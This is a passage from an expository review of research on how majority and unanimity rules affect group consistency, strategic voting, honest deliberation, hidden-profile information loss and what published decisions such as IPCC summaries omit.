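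For individuals, the average ratio was 1.020 between the first two sessions and 0.967 between the last two, and only the second differed significantly from 1. For groups, the ratios were 0.993 and 0.991, and neither differed significantly from 1. Denant-Boemont and colleagues also simulated a planner who combined members' individual answers without any polls. The planner's decisions were inconsistent between the last two sessions, so seeing each other's proposals appears to have made the groups more consistent.

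However, most groups were consistent because they refused to accept any less for being paid sooner. Groups refused in 80.6 per cent of decisions, compared with 42.3 per cent for individuals. A group that always refuses cannot contradict itself, so the result may reflect patience more than an ability to stick to plans. The experiment had no unanimity groups. Denant-Boemont and colleagues cite an earlier study in which unanimity produced more patient choices than majority voting, but more patient choices are not always more consistent.

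In *Collective decisions and intertemporal risk choices*, Dai and Wu (2026) registered a plan for a larger experiment with 200 groups of three. Half the groups will need unanimity and half a two-thirds majority. In half of the groups under each rule, one member will have two votes. Groups will choose between a certain payment now and a risky one that is either immediate or four weeks away, and will receive nothing if they deadlock. The experiment can show whether the rule affects how groups respond to risk and delay, but not whether a group later changes its mind, because the same groups do not return.

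### The experiments compared

| Study | What counted as consistency | Rules compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baillon and colleagues, dominance task | Not choosing a dominated lottery | Majority, unanimity, individuals | Groups did better than individuals under both rules, mainly because of discussion |
| Baillon and colleagues, Allais tasks | Choices that fit expected utility theory | Majority, unanimity, individuals | Groups did worse under both rules in the common ratio task; no lasting effect in the other |
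| Zhang and Casari | Switching to the gamble at most once | Unanimity, individuals | 95% of group choices were coherent, against 87.5% for individuals |
| Brunette and colleagues | None; measured attitudes to risk and ambiguity | Majority, unanimity, individuals | Less caution about risk under unanimity, but much of the gap also appeared when students chose alone |
| Curşeu and colleagues, 2013 | Correct answers to ten questions | Consensus, leader decides | Consensus groups scored higher, but below their best members |
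| Curseu and colleagues, 2016 | Same choice under different wording; ignoring past investment | Consensus, leader decides | Consensus reduced framing effects; escalation rose for money and fell for time |
| Meslec and colleagues | Closeness to an expert's ranking | Consensus, build on the best member, self-chosen rules | No significant difference between consensus and building on the best member |
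| Denant-Boemont and colleagues | Same choice between the same dates four weeks later | Majority after straw polls, individuals | Groups were more consistent, largely because they were more patient |
| Dai and Wu | None; measures responses to risk and delay | Two-thirds majority, unanimity | Planned |

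## Whether the voting rule changes what members reveal

In most of these experiments, every member of a group saw the same lotteries or questions. But members of a jury or a board often know different things, and they can share this knowledge through their votes or by talking. To study how voting rules affect what members share, economists use models and experiments in which each member receives a private, imperfect clue to the right answer.

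### Voting against one's own evidence

Under a unanimity rule, a single doubtful juror can prevent a conviction. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) argues that this protects innocent defendants less if jurors consider when their votes matter.

Suppose twelve jurors try a defendant who is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Each receives a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, and they vote without talking. Under veto unanimity, they convict only if all twelve vote guilty, and otherwise the defendant goes free.

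Consider a juror whose signal says innocent. If any of the other eleven votes innocent, the defendant goes free whatever this juror does. The vote therefore matters only if all eleven vote guilty. If they vote sincerely, meaning that each follows their own signal, they must have eleven guilty signals between them. Each guilty signal multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and the juror's own signal divides them by the same amount:

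(7/3)¹¹ × (3/7) = (7/3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,800 to 1

The juror should therefore vote guilty despite the innocent signal. Economists call this *strategic voting*.

But every juror can reason the same way. If they all vote guilty regardless of their signals, the other eleven votes provide no evidence. A juror with an innocent signal then has only that signal, which puts the odds of guilt at 3 to 7, and should vote innocent. In an equilibrium, where no juror gains by acting differently, the jurors therefore cannot all follow their signals or all ignore them.

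In the equilibrium, jurors with guilty signals vote guilty, and those with innocent signals vote guilty with some probability s. Each juror then votes guilty with probability 0.7 + 0.3s if the defendant is guilty and 0.3 + 0.7s if not. If jurors think that convicting an innocent person is exactly as bad as acquitting a guilty one, s has to satisfy

(3/7) × [(0.7 + 0.3s) / (0.3 + 0.7s)]¹¹ = 1

which gives s ≈ 0.82. The same calculation for other jury sizes gives these results:

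| Jurors | Vote guilty despite an innocent signal | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 14% | 50% |
| 6 | 65% | 19% | 52% |
| 12 | 82% | 21% | 52% |
| Very many | Almost 100% | 23% | 53% |

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's most surprising result is that larger juries convict more innocent people. If seven of twelve votes were enough to convict, sincere voting would be an equilibrium, and the jury would convict 4 per cent of innocent defendants and 88 per cent of guilty ones.

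The error rates depend heavily on how the jurors weigh convicting the innocent against acquitting the guilty. If they want to convict only when they are at least 90 per cent sure of guilt, a jury of twelve that must be unanimous convicts about 0.5 per cent of innocent defendants but only 14 per cent of guilty ones.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory in 2000 with groups of three and six, using coloured balls as signals. Without discussion, between 30 and 50 per cent of participants under unanimity voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own signal pointed to acquittal. The theory predicts 31 per cent for groups of three and 65 per cent for groups of six, so people voted strategically, but less often than predicted in groups of six. Contrary to the theory, unanimity produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule.

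The incentive to vote against one's own signal also depends on the effect of a veto. Under consensus unanimity, a split vote means no decision, so one vote can complete a unanimous decision for either option. Suppose five people must guess whether a box is mostly red or mostly blue, and each has drawn one ball that matches the box's main colour 70 per cent of the time. If everyone else votes sincerely, a member with a blue ball who votes blue produces a correct group decision 16.8 per cent of the time, compared with 7.2 per cent for voting red. Sincere voting is therefore an equilibrium, as Peter Coughlan showed in 2000. But without discussion, the group will deadlock 83 per cent of the time.

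### Honest talk under a veto

Real jurors talk before they vote. Coughlan added this to the model as a straw poll in which jurors could report their signals before the binding vote. They can report honestly under any rule if they all want the same verdict given the same evidence, but no rule guarantees honesty if they disagree about how much evidence is enough and know this about each other.

Jurors often don't know how cautious their colleagues are. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, argue that this uncertainty can make members honest under majority rule but not under unanimity. In their example, three jurors each receive a signal. Cautious jurors want to convict only if all three signals indicate guilt, while bold jurors want to convict if at least one does. No juror knows which type the others are.

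If a bold juror has an innocent signal and the other two report honestly, then under unanimity the bold juror's report can change the verdict only when both of the others have guilty signals and at least one of them is cautious. In that case, an honest report would lead to an acquittal, and a false one to the conviction the bold juror wants. Lying carries no risk, because if neither of the others has a guilty signal, the bold juror can still vote to acquit.

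Under majority rule, the same lie can backfire. If the other two are also bold and both have innocent signals, a false report persuades them to convict someone whom all three would have acquitted, and the liar can't stop them. Let q be the probability that any other juror is cautious and p the accuracy of the signals. The bold juror will be honest if

(1 − q)² × [p³ + (1 − p)³] ≥ q² × p(1 − p)

The left side is the chance that a lie would backfire, and the right side is the chance that it would work. A cautious juror with a guilty signal faces the same choice in reverse. With signals that are 70 per cent accurate, both types are honest if q is between about 43 and 57 per cent. With 90 per cent accuracy, the range widens to 26 to 74 per cent. Outside these ranges, one type has a reason to lie under majority rule too. *In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation* (2007) similarly concludes that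 honest talk requires every type of member to be optimistic that most of the group shares their preferences.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen then prove more generally that, under their assumptions, full honesty is possible under unanimity only if all members are certain to agree once they have the same information. In that case, it is possible under any rule. They conclude that asking members to declare their biases before a discussion, which many boards regard as good practice, removes the uncertainty that can keep them honest.

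This seriously challenges the view that members share more when they need everyone's agreement, but it concerns only whether members are fully honest. Austen-Smith and Feddersen leave open which rule leads members to share more when they reveal only part of what they know.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen also assume that members cannot check each other's claims. If jurors could hide their signals but not fake them, unanimity could do better. A bold juror with an innocent signal could only show it or stay silent. A cautious juror with a guilty signal could safely show it, because a veto would still prevent an unwanted conviction. The others would therefore know that anyone who stayed silent had an innocent signal. Under majority rule, a cautious juror might hide a guilty signal so that two bold colleagues wouldn't convict on it alone. Library board members who can ask to see the boiler's warranty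 are closer to the case where signals can't be faked.

### When talk is free

*Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) makes the strongest argument that the voting rule matters little. In its model, members can talk however they like before voting, in public or in private, for as many rounds as they want. The paper proves that every voting rule short of unanimity then makes the same set of outcomes possible, whatever the members know or want.

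In one example, four jurors each have a signal that is 75 per cent accurate. Jurors 1 and 2 want to convict if the chance of guilt is at least 40 per cent, while jurors 3 and 4 require at least 60 per cent. If two of the four signals point to guilt, the chance of guilt is 50 per cent, and the jurors disagree.

Suppose the jurors vote without talking, and two votes are enough to convict. In one equilibrium, the first three jurors follow their signals and juror 4 always votes to acquit. The jury then convicts whenever at least two of the first three jurors have guilty signals. If conviction takes three votes, the jury can produce the same verdicts only if juror 4 always votes to convict. But juror 4's vote would decide the case when exactly two of the others vote to convict. In that case, if juror 4's own signal is innocent, the chance of guilt is only 50 per cent, so juror 4 would rather acquit.

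Talking before the vote removes the difference between the rules. The jurors can report their signals, use the reports to settle on a verdict, and then all vote for it. Juror 4 may dislike the verdict but gains nothing by voting differently, because changing one vote out of four can't alter the outcome under either rule. The jurors' reasons for reporting honestly depend on how the group uses their reports, not on how many votes it needs afterwards. The jury can therefore reach the same verdicts under either rule.

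The argument fails for unanimity because a single member can overturn the agreement when the votes are counted. Every outcome that is possible under unanimity is also possible under the other rules, but some outcomes that are possible under the other rules are not possible under unanimity. The result extends to choices among more than two options, as long as no single member can block any of them.

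Gerardi and Yariv show that the proof doesn't rely on the odd assumption that people vote for things they dislike just because their votes don't matter, provided that no member favours one option whatever the evidence. A more important limitation is that the proof concerns only what groups *can* achieve. A rule that allows a well-informed decision usually also allows one in which members ignore each other, and two groups with the same possible outcomes may reach different decisions.

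Goeree and Yariv (2011) compared simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity in experimental groups whose members had either common or conflicting interests. Without discussion, the rules led to clearly different decisions. When members could talk freely, these differences shrank and decisions improved under every rule. Even members with conflicting interests were mostly honest, contrary to the theory. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey had already found that a straw poll removed most of the difference between majority and unanimity, although participants were less honest than in Coughlan's model.

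These results support the third view better than any of the proofs do. People may dislike lying, or may not work out when a lie would help them. But the participants were strangers playing for small sums, and a board member who stands to lose a local library may be more willing to mislead. Group size may also matter. Odora, in *Deliberation and Voting*, finds that when voters' interests partly conflict, honest talk is not an equilibrium under any rule if the electorate is large enough.

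### When talk is costly

Talking takes time, so members may prefer to vote without it. Puca and colleagues tested whether this brings back the differences between voting rules. In Rome, 485 participants worked in groups of five, with new groups in every round. Each drew a ball from a box in which seven of the ten balls were the same colour, then decided whether to join an online chat. Chatting was free for some groups, while members of others each paid 20 or 60 units a minute, out of a prize of 100 for choosing the right colour.

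A group that pools all five draws is right 83.7 per cent of the time. A majority vote without discussion is just as accurate if everyone votes sincerely, so discussion should add nothing under majority rule. Under consensus unanimity, members who don't talk can expect only 17.6 units each because the group usually deadlocks, so discussion can add up to 66 units per member. Under veto unanimity, discussion adds 17 units per member, which is the expected loss from strategic voting without discussion.

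In the table, the best choice is the colour that the five draws together made more likely, and a deadlock does not count as a best choice. The share choosing the right colour also depends on luck, because the five draws can favour the wrong colour.

| Cost of talk | Percentage of groups that | Majority | Veto unanimity | Consensus unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Talked | 100 | 90 | 100 |
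| Free | Made the best choice | 96 | 86 | 94 |
| Free | Chose the right colour | 73 | 69 | 79 |
| Low | Talked | 49 | 33 | 99 |
| Low | Made the best choice | 76 | 77 | 83 |
| Low | Chose the right colour | 68 | 72 | 61 |
| High | Talked | 53 | 7 | 100 |
| High | Made the best choice | 87 | 71 | 82 |
| High | Chose the right colour | 76 | 71 | 61 |

When talking was free, majority and consensus groups made about equally good choices, as Goeree and Yariv would expect. When it was costly, almost all consensus groups still talked, but most veto groups did not.

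Much of this gap could come from the number of members needed to start a chat. If each member independently wanted to talk 60 per cent of the time, a chat would start in 99 per cent of groups under consensus, where one member is enough, in 68 per cent under majority rule, where three are needed, and in 8 per cent under the veto, where all five are needed. Puca and colleagues report that members' own wishes also differed between the rules, so these thresholds don't explain the whole gap. Still, a board that votes by majority could get some of the same benefit by letting any member call for a discussion.

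Once a chat began, the voting rule hardly affected whether members shared what they knew. Under every rule, at least 99 per cent of the groups that talked shared their draws. At the high cost, all the consensus groups also discussed how to vote, compared with about 30 per cent of the majority and veto groups. Members therefore revealed more private information under consensus because more groups talked, but much of the additional conversation was about avoiding a deadlock.

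Consensus groups failed to decide in 8 per cent of rounds at the low cost and 16 per cent at the high cost. In the rounds where they did decide, they made the best choice 90 and 97 per cent of the time, significantly more often than majority groups when the two costs are combined. If deadlocks count as failures, there was no significant difference. Leaving deadlocks out may make consensus look better than it is, because groups with mixed evidence are probably more likely to deadlock.

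Puca and colleagues' other measure is how often groups avoided a wrong decision, so a deadlock counts as a success. That makes sense for a jury if a new trial will follow, but less so for a board that needs to get a broken boiler fixed. Consensus groups also paid more to talk. At the low cost, the average chat cost each member 13 units under consensus and 5 under majority rule, where only half the groups talked.

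The case for consensus was stronger in later rounds, when one randomly chosen member drew three balls instead of one and so knew more than the others. A majority vote gives such an expert no extra weight, so other members have more to gain by talking to the expert. At the low cost, consensus groups chose the right colour 86 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for majority groups. At the high cost, consensus groups were right 77 per cent of the time and majority groups 84 per cent. Veto groups did worst at both costs.

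### Answering for one's own vote

In these experiments, members cared only about the group's decision and the cost of reaching it. In real committees, people also care about how they voted. An expert who votes to approve a drug may be blamed if it proves harmful, and a juror may feel guilty about convicting someone who turns out to be innocent. At the library, a board member might think a branch has to close but not want the neighbours to see a vote for closing it.

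Under majority rule, that member can hope that five others will vote for closure, and may exaggerate the branch's problems to persuade them. Under unanimity, the branch closes only if every member votes for closure, so nobody can leave the unpopular vote to the others. Breitmoser and Valasek (2017), in *A rationale for unanimity in committees*, argue that this can make members more honest.

They tested the idea with 186 participants in Berlin, who each made 50 decisions in changing groups of three. Each member received a red or blue signal that was right 60 per cent of the time, and sent the others a message about its colour. Everyone earned 40 points if the group chose correctly, but anyone who voted red earned another 10 points, whether or not red was correct. In a second version, the amounts were 35 and 15. When blue was right, a member under majority rule therefore earned the most by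 voting red while the other two voted blue.

As this suggests, some participants who received a red signal told the others it was blue and then voted red. Breitmoser and Valasek classify 20 to 26 per cent of participants under majority rule as free-riders of this kind, and essentially none under unanimity.

| Percentage of cases | Majority, small bonus | Unanimity, small bonus | Majority, large bonus | Unanimity, large bonus |
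|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest message after a red signal | 90 | 96 | 79 | 94 |
| Honest message after a blue signal | 84 | 86 | 87 | 86 |
| Group chose red when red was best for members | 80 | 79 | 88 | 86 |
| Group chose blue when blue was best for members | 61 | 83 | 60 | 83 |

Raising the bonus roughly doubled the number of false messages after red signals under majority rule but hardly changed it under unanimity. Participants under majority rule also gave less weight to each other's messages, which was sensible because more of the messages were false.

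The choice that was best for members could differ from the one most likely to be right. When two signals were blue and one was red, blue was right 60 per cent of the time. Choosing blue instead of red raised the chance of being right by 20 percentage points, which was worth 8 points to each member, but each gave up a bonus of at least 10 points. Blue was therefore best for members only when all three signals were blue. A patient waiting for a drug would want the committee to ignore its members' bonuses. Participants also chose blue more often under unanimity when only two signals were blue, but the difference shrank as they gained experience.

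The procedure also helped unanimity in a way that an ordinary veto would not. Groups had three attempts to agree, and if they failed, the experimenters counted every vote as red and paid everyone the bonus, so members who had voted blue still received it. On a real committee, the minutes might show that seven members voted for an unpopular closure and two blocked it. The seven would then be blamed for their votes even though the closure failed. The extra attempts also gave members more chances to communicate, although Breitmoser and Valasek checked for this.

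### Which rule draws out more

| Condition | Rule that draws out more private information | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Shared interests, free talk | No clear difference between majority and consensus unanimity | Goeree and Yariv; Puca and colleagues |
| Shared interests, costly talk | Consensus unanimity, with more deadlocks | Puca and colleagues |
| Members disagree about how much evidence is enough and can't check each other's claims | Majority, if members are unsure of each other's views | Austen-Smith and Feddersen's theory; Goeree and Yariv found little difference in practice |
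| Members disagree in the same way but can check each other's claims | Possibly unanimity | Reasoning from the same theory |
| Members gain or suffer personally from how they vote | Unanimity, if nobody pays for a failed attempt | Breitmoser and Valasek |

The type of unanimity matters in every row. Under a veto, one member can insist on the default, whereas under consensus unanimity the board keeps talking until everyone can accept a proposal. Results for the veto are therefore poor evidence against consensus unanimity, and results for consensus unanimity are equally poor evidence in favour of the veto.

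Several conditions can apply at once. If the library board has to close a branch, its members may have opposed interests, which is a reason to prefer majority rule, and their neighbours may be watching how they vote, which is a reason to prefer unanimity. Asking for attendance figures and repair bills that everyone can check may help the board more than choosing between the rules, because members then can't mislead each other as easily under either one.

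## What is lost in discussion and in the record

Members sometimes hide what they know on purpose, but groups also lose information when everyone is honest and wants the same result. During discussion, members may fail to mention a fact, or the group may hear it and not use it. The published decision may also leave out doubts and disagreements that the group took seriously. A decision rule can affect what is lost in discussion without affecting what is lost in the record, and vice versa.

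### Hidden profiles

Psychologists use *hidden profiles* to study how groups lose information in discussion. In these tasks, the best option becomes clear only when members pool facts they hold separately. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the method in 1985. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018) gives a simple example in which three people choose between two candidates.

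| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that all three members know | 3 weaknesses | 3 strengths |
| Extra facts that each member alone knows | 2 strengths | 2 weaknesses |
| What each member sees | 2 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 2 weaknesses |
| All the facts together | 6 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 6 weaknesses |

If every fact matters equally, A is clearly better, but each member prefers B. If they vote before talking, B wins 3 to 0, which is enough under any rule. A chair who asks whether anyone can't live with B will hear no objection either. The members can discover the mistake only by discussing the options.

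Discussion favours the shared facts, however, because more people can bring them up. Suppose each member mentions a random half of the facts they know. On average, the group will hear 88 per cent of the facts that all three know (1 − 0.5³), but only 50 per cent of those that one member knows. If each strength counts as +1 and each weakness as −1, A's lead over B shrinks from 6 points on all the facts to an average of 0.75 on the facts mentioned.

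Real groups show the same bias. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's *Information Sharing and Team Performance* combined 72 studies with 4,795 groups. Groups spent much more time on shared than on unshared information, with a correlation of 0.69, where equal time would give a figure near zero. Groups that discussed more unshared information also performed better (0.50). But teams shared less when they had the most to gain from pooling their knowledge, which was when their members were less alike and when fewer of them could have found the answer alone.

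Another meta-analysis (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) covered 65 studies of hidden profiles. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that it found groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the profile was hidden than when every member had all the facts.

In the experiment in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, most groups chose an inferior option even though their members had the same preferences and a financial reason to choose well, so conflicting interests don't explain these failures. The main cause was faulty memory. Members could usually correct someone who misremembered a shared fact, but nobody could correct a mistake about a fact that only one person had been given.

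Repetition adds to the problem. Fiedler and colleagues played recorded descriptions of four applicants for a shared flat to people who listened alone. One applicant had six strengths and two weaknesses, and another had three of each. Without repetition, listeners rated them 60 and 46 out of 100. When the recording repeated the weaker applicant's strengths and the stronger applicant's weaknesses, listeners rated the stronger applicant 55 and the weaker one 56. Warning listeners to ignore repetitions did not help. The stronger applicant still scored 55, and the weaker one scored 60. In a second experiment, the stronger applicant stayed ahead, but by less than half the original margin. A longer discussion may therefore help little if members spend the extra time repeating what everybody knows.

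### Hearing a fact and using it

Even a group that hears the right facts may not act on them. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. All 30 facts together gave the best city 6 points and the next best 2, but each member's own facts favoured the second-best city. The groups had ten minutes to discuss online. Some groups had no help, some saw a reminder to share what they knew, and others had a facilitator, either a person or a language model, who knew nothing about the cities.

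Alsobay and colleagues recorded which facts came up in discussion and worked out which city those facts favoured. This let them distinguish groups that had not heard enough facts to choose well from groups that had but still chose badly.

| Help | Groups whose discussed facts favoured the best city | Groups that chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 31% |
| Reminder | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 30% |
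| Language model | 63% | 23% |

Without help, 60 per cent of the groups brought up enough of the right facts, but only 31 per cent chose the best city, so many groups had the facts they needed and still chose a worse one. Groups with the language model as facilitator brought up about three more facts than groups with no facilitator, partly because the model called on quiet members by name, but the differences in the final choices could have been due to chance. Members gave more weight to facts about the city they had favoured at the start than to facts about the best one.

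Members can reduce this bias by waiting to state their preferences. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which some groups shared their preferences first and others began with the facts. The best option won in 7 per cent of the groups that started with preferences and 40 per cent of those that started with facts. A board that opens with a show of hands therefore risks missing the best option, whether it plans to decide by majority or is checking how close it is to consensus.

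Nicholson and colleagues tested another remedy, asking groups to imagine that their decision had turned out badly and to explain why. This improved both the exchange of information and the decisions in a hiring task. In an earlier study, making each member argue for a different candidate brought out more unshared facts but did not improve the decisions.

### Mock juries under three rules

None of these experiments compared majority rule with unanimity. The best-known study to do so is *Inside the Jury*, by Hastie, Penrod and Pennington (1983). They showed a filmed murder trial to 69 mock juries of twelve and required twelve, ten or eight votes for a verdict, depending on the jury. Some American courts had by then relaxed the traditional requirements. In a review of the book, Moss called the unanimous twelve-member jury "fast becoming a relic of the common law".

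Juries that needed all twelve votes deliberated longest and examined the evidence most thoroughly. Those that needed only eight or ten tended to vote earlier and organise their discussion around the possible verdicts, which is close to stating preferences first. Jurors in small factions also spoke less under these rules, since the larger faction could win without answering them. Under unanimity, jurors were still correcting mistakes and asking the judge for guidance after eight had agreed, which is when a jury that needed only eight votes could have stopped.

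This is strong evidence against the claim that a need for agreement silences the minority. It is weaker evidence about private information, because all the jurors had watched the same film. The majority juries mainly lost details of the evidence that members had forgotten or misunderstood, and the opinions of people who had little reason to keep talking. Verdicts did not differ much between the rules, so the more thorough discussions changed few outcomes.

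In *Quality of decision making and group norms*, Postmes, Spears and Cihangir (2001) encouraged some groups to maintain consensus and others to think critically, then gave them a task in which members held different facts. Only the critical norm improved decisions. Groups with the consensus norm also placed more value on information that everyone already had.

These findings are compatible because a unanimity rule gives a dissenter power, so the others have to listen, while a norm of agreement gives the dissenter a reason to keep quiet. Lawless's criticism of consensus-seeking fits the norm better than the rule, and a board that votes by majority can have the same norm if its members dislike open disagreement. A consensus-seeking board may have the rule, the norm or both, and it will lose the most information if it has only the norm.

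### Teams that vote after sharing

The effect of voting also depends on what members do before they vote. Schippers and Rus studied 81 teams of four, made up mostly of working professionals, that ran a simulated fruit juice company for seven weeks. Each member handled sales, purchasing, operations or the supply chain, and received emails the others did not see. After the game, members reported how their team had made decisions and whether they thought performing well had required sharing and discussing as much information as possible.

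Greater use of majority decisions had no significant overall effect on the company's return on investment. But it was associated with higher returns in teams that strongly believed in sharing information and lower returns in teams that didn't. Both patterns were clearest when the team had no obvious leader, although the link to higher returns in those teams fell just short of statistical significance. Schippers and Rus suggest that a dominant leader can sway the votes regardless of the facts others contribute.

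On average, only 10 per cent of a team's respondents said their team had made majority decisions, so the findings depend on a small number of teams. The alternatives included both unanimity and decisions by one dominant member, which makes this a poor test of majority rule against consensus. Members also described their methods after seeing their results in each round, which may have influenced their answers.

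### Discussion against counting

If discussion loses so much, a group might do better to collect its members' opinions and combine them. In *Wisdom of crowds and collective decision-making in a survival situation*, Hamada, Nakayama and Saiki (2020) compared the two approaches using 25 groups of four or five Japanese students. Each student ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon. The groups were then told to agree on a ranking without voting or giving in merely to avoid conflict.

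Hamada and colleagues also combined the students' own rankings with a Borda count, which gives 15 points to each member's first choice, 14 to the second and so on, and adds them up. They scored every ranking by its distance from the NASA experts' ranking, so a lower score is better. Individuals averaged 47.0, the Borda count 40.0 and the groups that talked 36.9. Both methods clearly beat the average individual, but the difference between them could have been due to chance, and on average neither matched the group's best member.

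With only 25 groups, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from discussion. Earlier results that Hamada and colleagues cite are mixed. Groups that agreed on answers to general knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, were more accurate than the average of their members' separate estimates. For the prices of household goods, averaging separate estimates was more accurate than group discussion.

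Groups can also use a minority's knowledge without discussion. In *Best-of-n decision making by human groups* (Coucke, Dorigo and colleagues, 2026), groups of seven to ten people steered vehicles around a virtual landscape and tried to gather on the largest of four sites within 100 seconds. They could see each other move but could not communicate in any other way. In some rounds, two members saw an arrow above the correct site, and the others did not know who these two were. In those rounds, groups agreed on the right site 98 per cent of the time, however hard it was to tell the sites apart. Without informed members, groups were slower and did worse when the sites were similar in size.

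The two informed members acted more independently than the rest, and the others had to join them or fail. In a quick majority vote, the informed members would have had two votes out of as many as ten. But Coucke and colleagues did not test majority voting, and the others could often see for themselves which site was larger. Each informed member also knew the whole answer, whereas in a hidden profile every member holds a different part of it, and members cannot convey details such as a candidate's strengths by stopping on a circle. Groups agreed on a wrong site in 57 of the 554 rounds.

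The evidence does not support a general claim that consensus-seeking loses more information in discussion than majority rule. The mock juries suggest that it loses less, and the clearest evidence that it loses more concerns groups that valued agreement for its own sake.

### Nine votes in bits

The record can lose information even after an excellent discussion. When only the votes matter, this loss can be measured in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

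Suppose the nine members of a library board vote on whether to replace the boiler, and each is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of votes, so a list of who voted for what carries 9 bits. The tally carries less, because many combinations produce the same count. If pₖ is the probability of k votes in favour, the information in the tally is

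−Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ = C(9, k) / 512

and C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of nine. This comes to about 2.6 bits. The winning option alone carries 1 bit.

| What the board publishes | Information | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's vote | 9 bits | 0 |
| The tally | 2.6 bits | 6.4 bits |
| The winning option | 1 bit | 8 bits |

The loss depends on what the board publishes. If a majority board announces "We recommend a new boiler" without the tally, it loses 8 of the 9 bits. A consensus board that starts with the same split and publishes the same sentence loses just as much. If the consensus board adds that all nine members now support the recommendation, readers learn everyone's final position but not the initial split.

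These figures apply when each vote is equally likely to go either way. If each member instead has a 90 per cent chance of voting for whatever the staff propose, the named votes carry 4.2 bits, the tally 1.8 and the winning option only about 0.01. Nearly all the information is then in the dissent, because readers could have guessed the result.

A tally can also show how likely a result is to be correct. In the earlier example, half of boilers are failing and each member independently judges correctly 70 per cent of the time. Each vote shifts the odds by a factor of 7/3, as the jurors' signals did, so a 5 to 4 decision is right 70 per cent of the time, a 6 to 3 decision 93 per cent and a 7 to 2 decision almost 99 per cent. Someone who sees only the winning option can't tell these cases apart. As with Condorcet's theorem, the figures no longer hold once members have influenced one another.

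The form of the vote also affects how much information it can record. Each student in the experiment by Hamada and colleagues ranked 15 items. There are about 1.3 trillion possible rankings, so a ranking can carry up to about 40 bits, compared with at most 3.9 bits for a single vote for the most useful item. The success of the Borda count therefore supports collecting detailed opinions, but it provides little evidence about how well a simple majority vote on one proposal works.

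Bits do not measure relevance, however. The council that pays for a new boiler may have no use for the names of the four members who opposed it, but could save thousands by knowing their reason, which is that the old one is under warranty until March. Even a full list of votes omits that reason, and it does not distinguish a member who barely prefers a new boiler from one who is certain the old one is dangerous.

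### Ice sheets in a consensus report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change faced this problem in its 2007 report. Scientists write the panel's reports, and its member governments approve the summaries by consensus, line by line. The 2007 summary projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range excluded future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, which the models of the time could not represent well.

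In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued that the drive for agreement had led the panel to play down what it understood least. Governments already knew the climate was warming and needed a full account of the uncertainty more than another agreed number. A reader who saw only the range could easily take 59 centimetres for the worst case. Oppenheimer and colleagues wanted the panel to give more weight to evidence from outside the standard models and to describe where its experts disagreed.

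Susan Solomon and other scientists who worked on the report replied in 2008 that it had not hidden the problem. The summary stated that the range left out these changes in ice flow. It included an example in which these changes added 10 to 20 centimetres to the upper figures, and warned that larger values were possible.

The panel had discussed the ice sheets and put its doubts in writing, so the information was not lost altogether. But it was missing from the numbers, which people were most likely to repeat. A majority vote would not have solved this. If five of nine experts put the upper limit at 60 centimetres and four put it at 150, the result of the vote is 60, and the higher estimate is lost unless someone publishes it.

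The panel later changed what it published. Its 2021 report gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 if emissions were very high, but added that a rise approaching 2 metres was possible because the behaviour of the ice sheets was uncertain. Governments still approved the summary by consensus, so the procedure did not prevent them from agreeing to report this uncertainty.

Consensus drafting can hide disagreement. Members who disagree about a sentence can settle the matter by deleting it, and readers will never know that it existed. A vote produces a count that the group can publish, so boards that decide by majority can record disagreement more easily. They lose that advantage if they announce only the result.

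### Minority reports and confidence

A *minority report* restores some of the missing reasons. If the library board votes 5 to 4 for a new boiler, the four can attach a page about the warranty, and the council can check the warranty date. A consensus board can do the same by letting members who stand aside explain why. The report is most useful when it contains a claim that others can test or a condition that would change its writers' minds. The council learns little more from a general statement of unhappiness than from the tally.

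Members with mild doubts may not write a minority report, because it takes effort. Minority reports can also weaken the discussion, because the majority may stop listening once dissenters can record their objections elsewhere. A board can limit this by asking for the minority's draft before the final vote and requiring the majority to answer it.

Strength of view is harder to recover. One method is to ask members how confident they are and give the more confident ones more weight. Hamada and colleagues asked for confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 and calculated each member's weight as

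wᵢ = e^(k·cᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(k·cⱼ)

where cᵢ is member i's confidence and k determines how much confidence matters. When k is 0, everyone counts equally. When k is 1, three members with confidence 1, 3 and 5 receive about 2, 12 and 87 per cent of the weight.

Weighting members' judgments by confidence did not help the real groups. Their average error was 41.1 with the weights and 40.0 without them, and confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. In simulations with up to 50 members, moderate weighting improved the result. In a group of four or five, one confident but mistaken member can outweigh everyone else, while in a large group such mistakes are more likely to cancel out.

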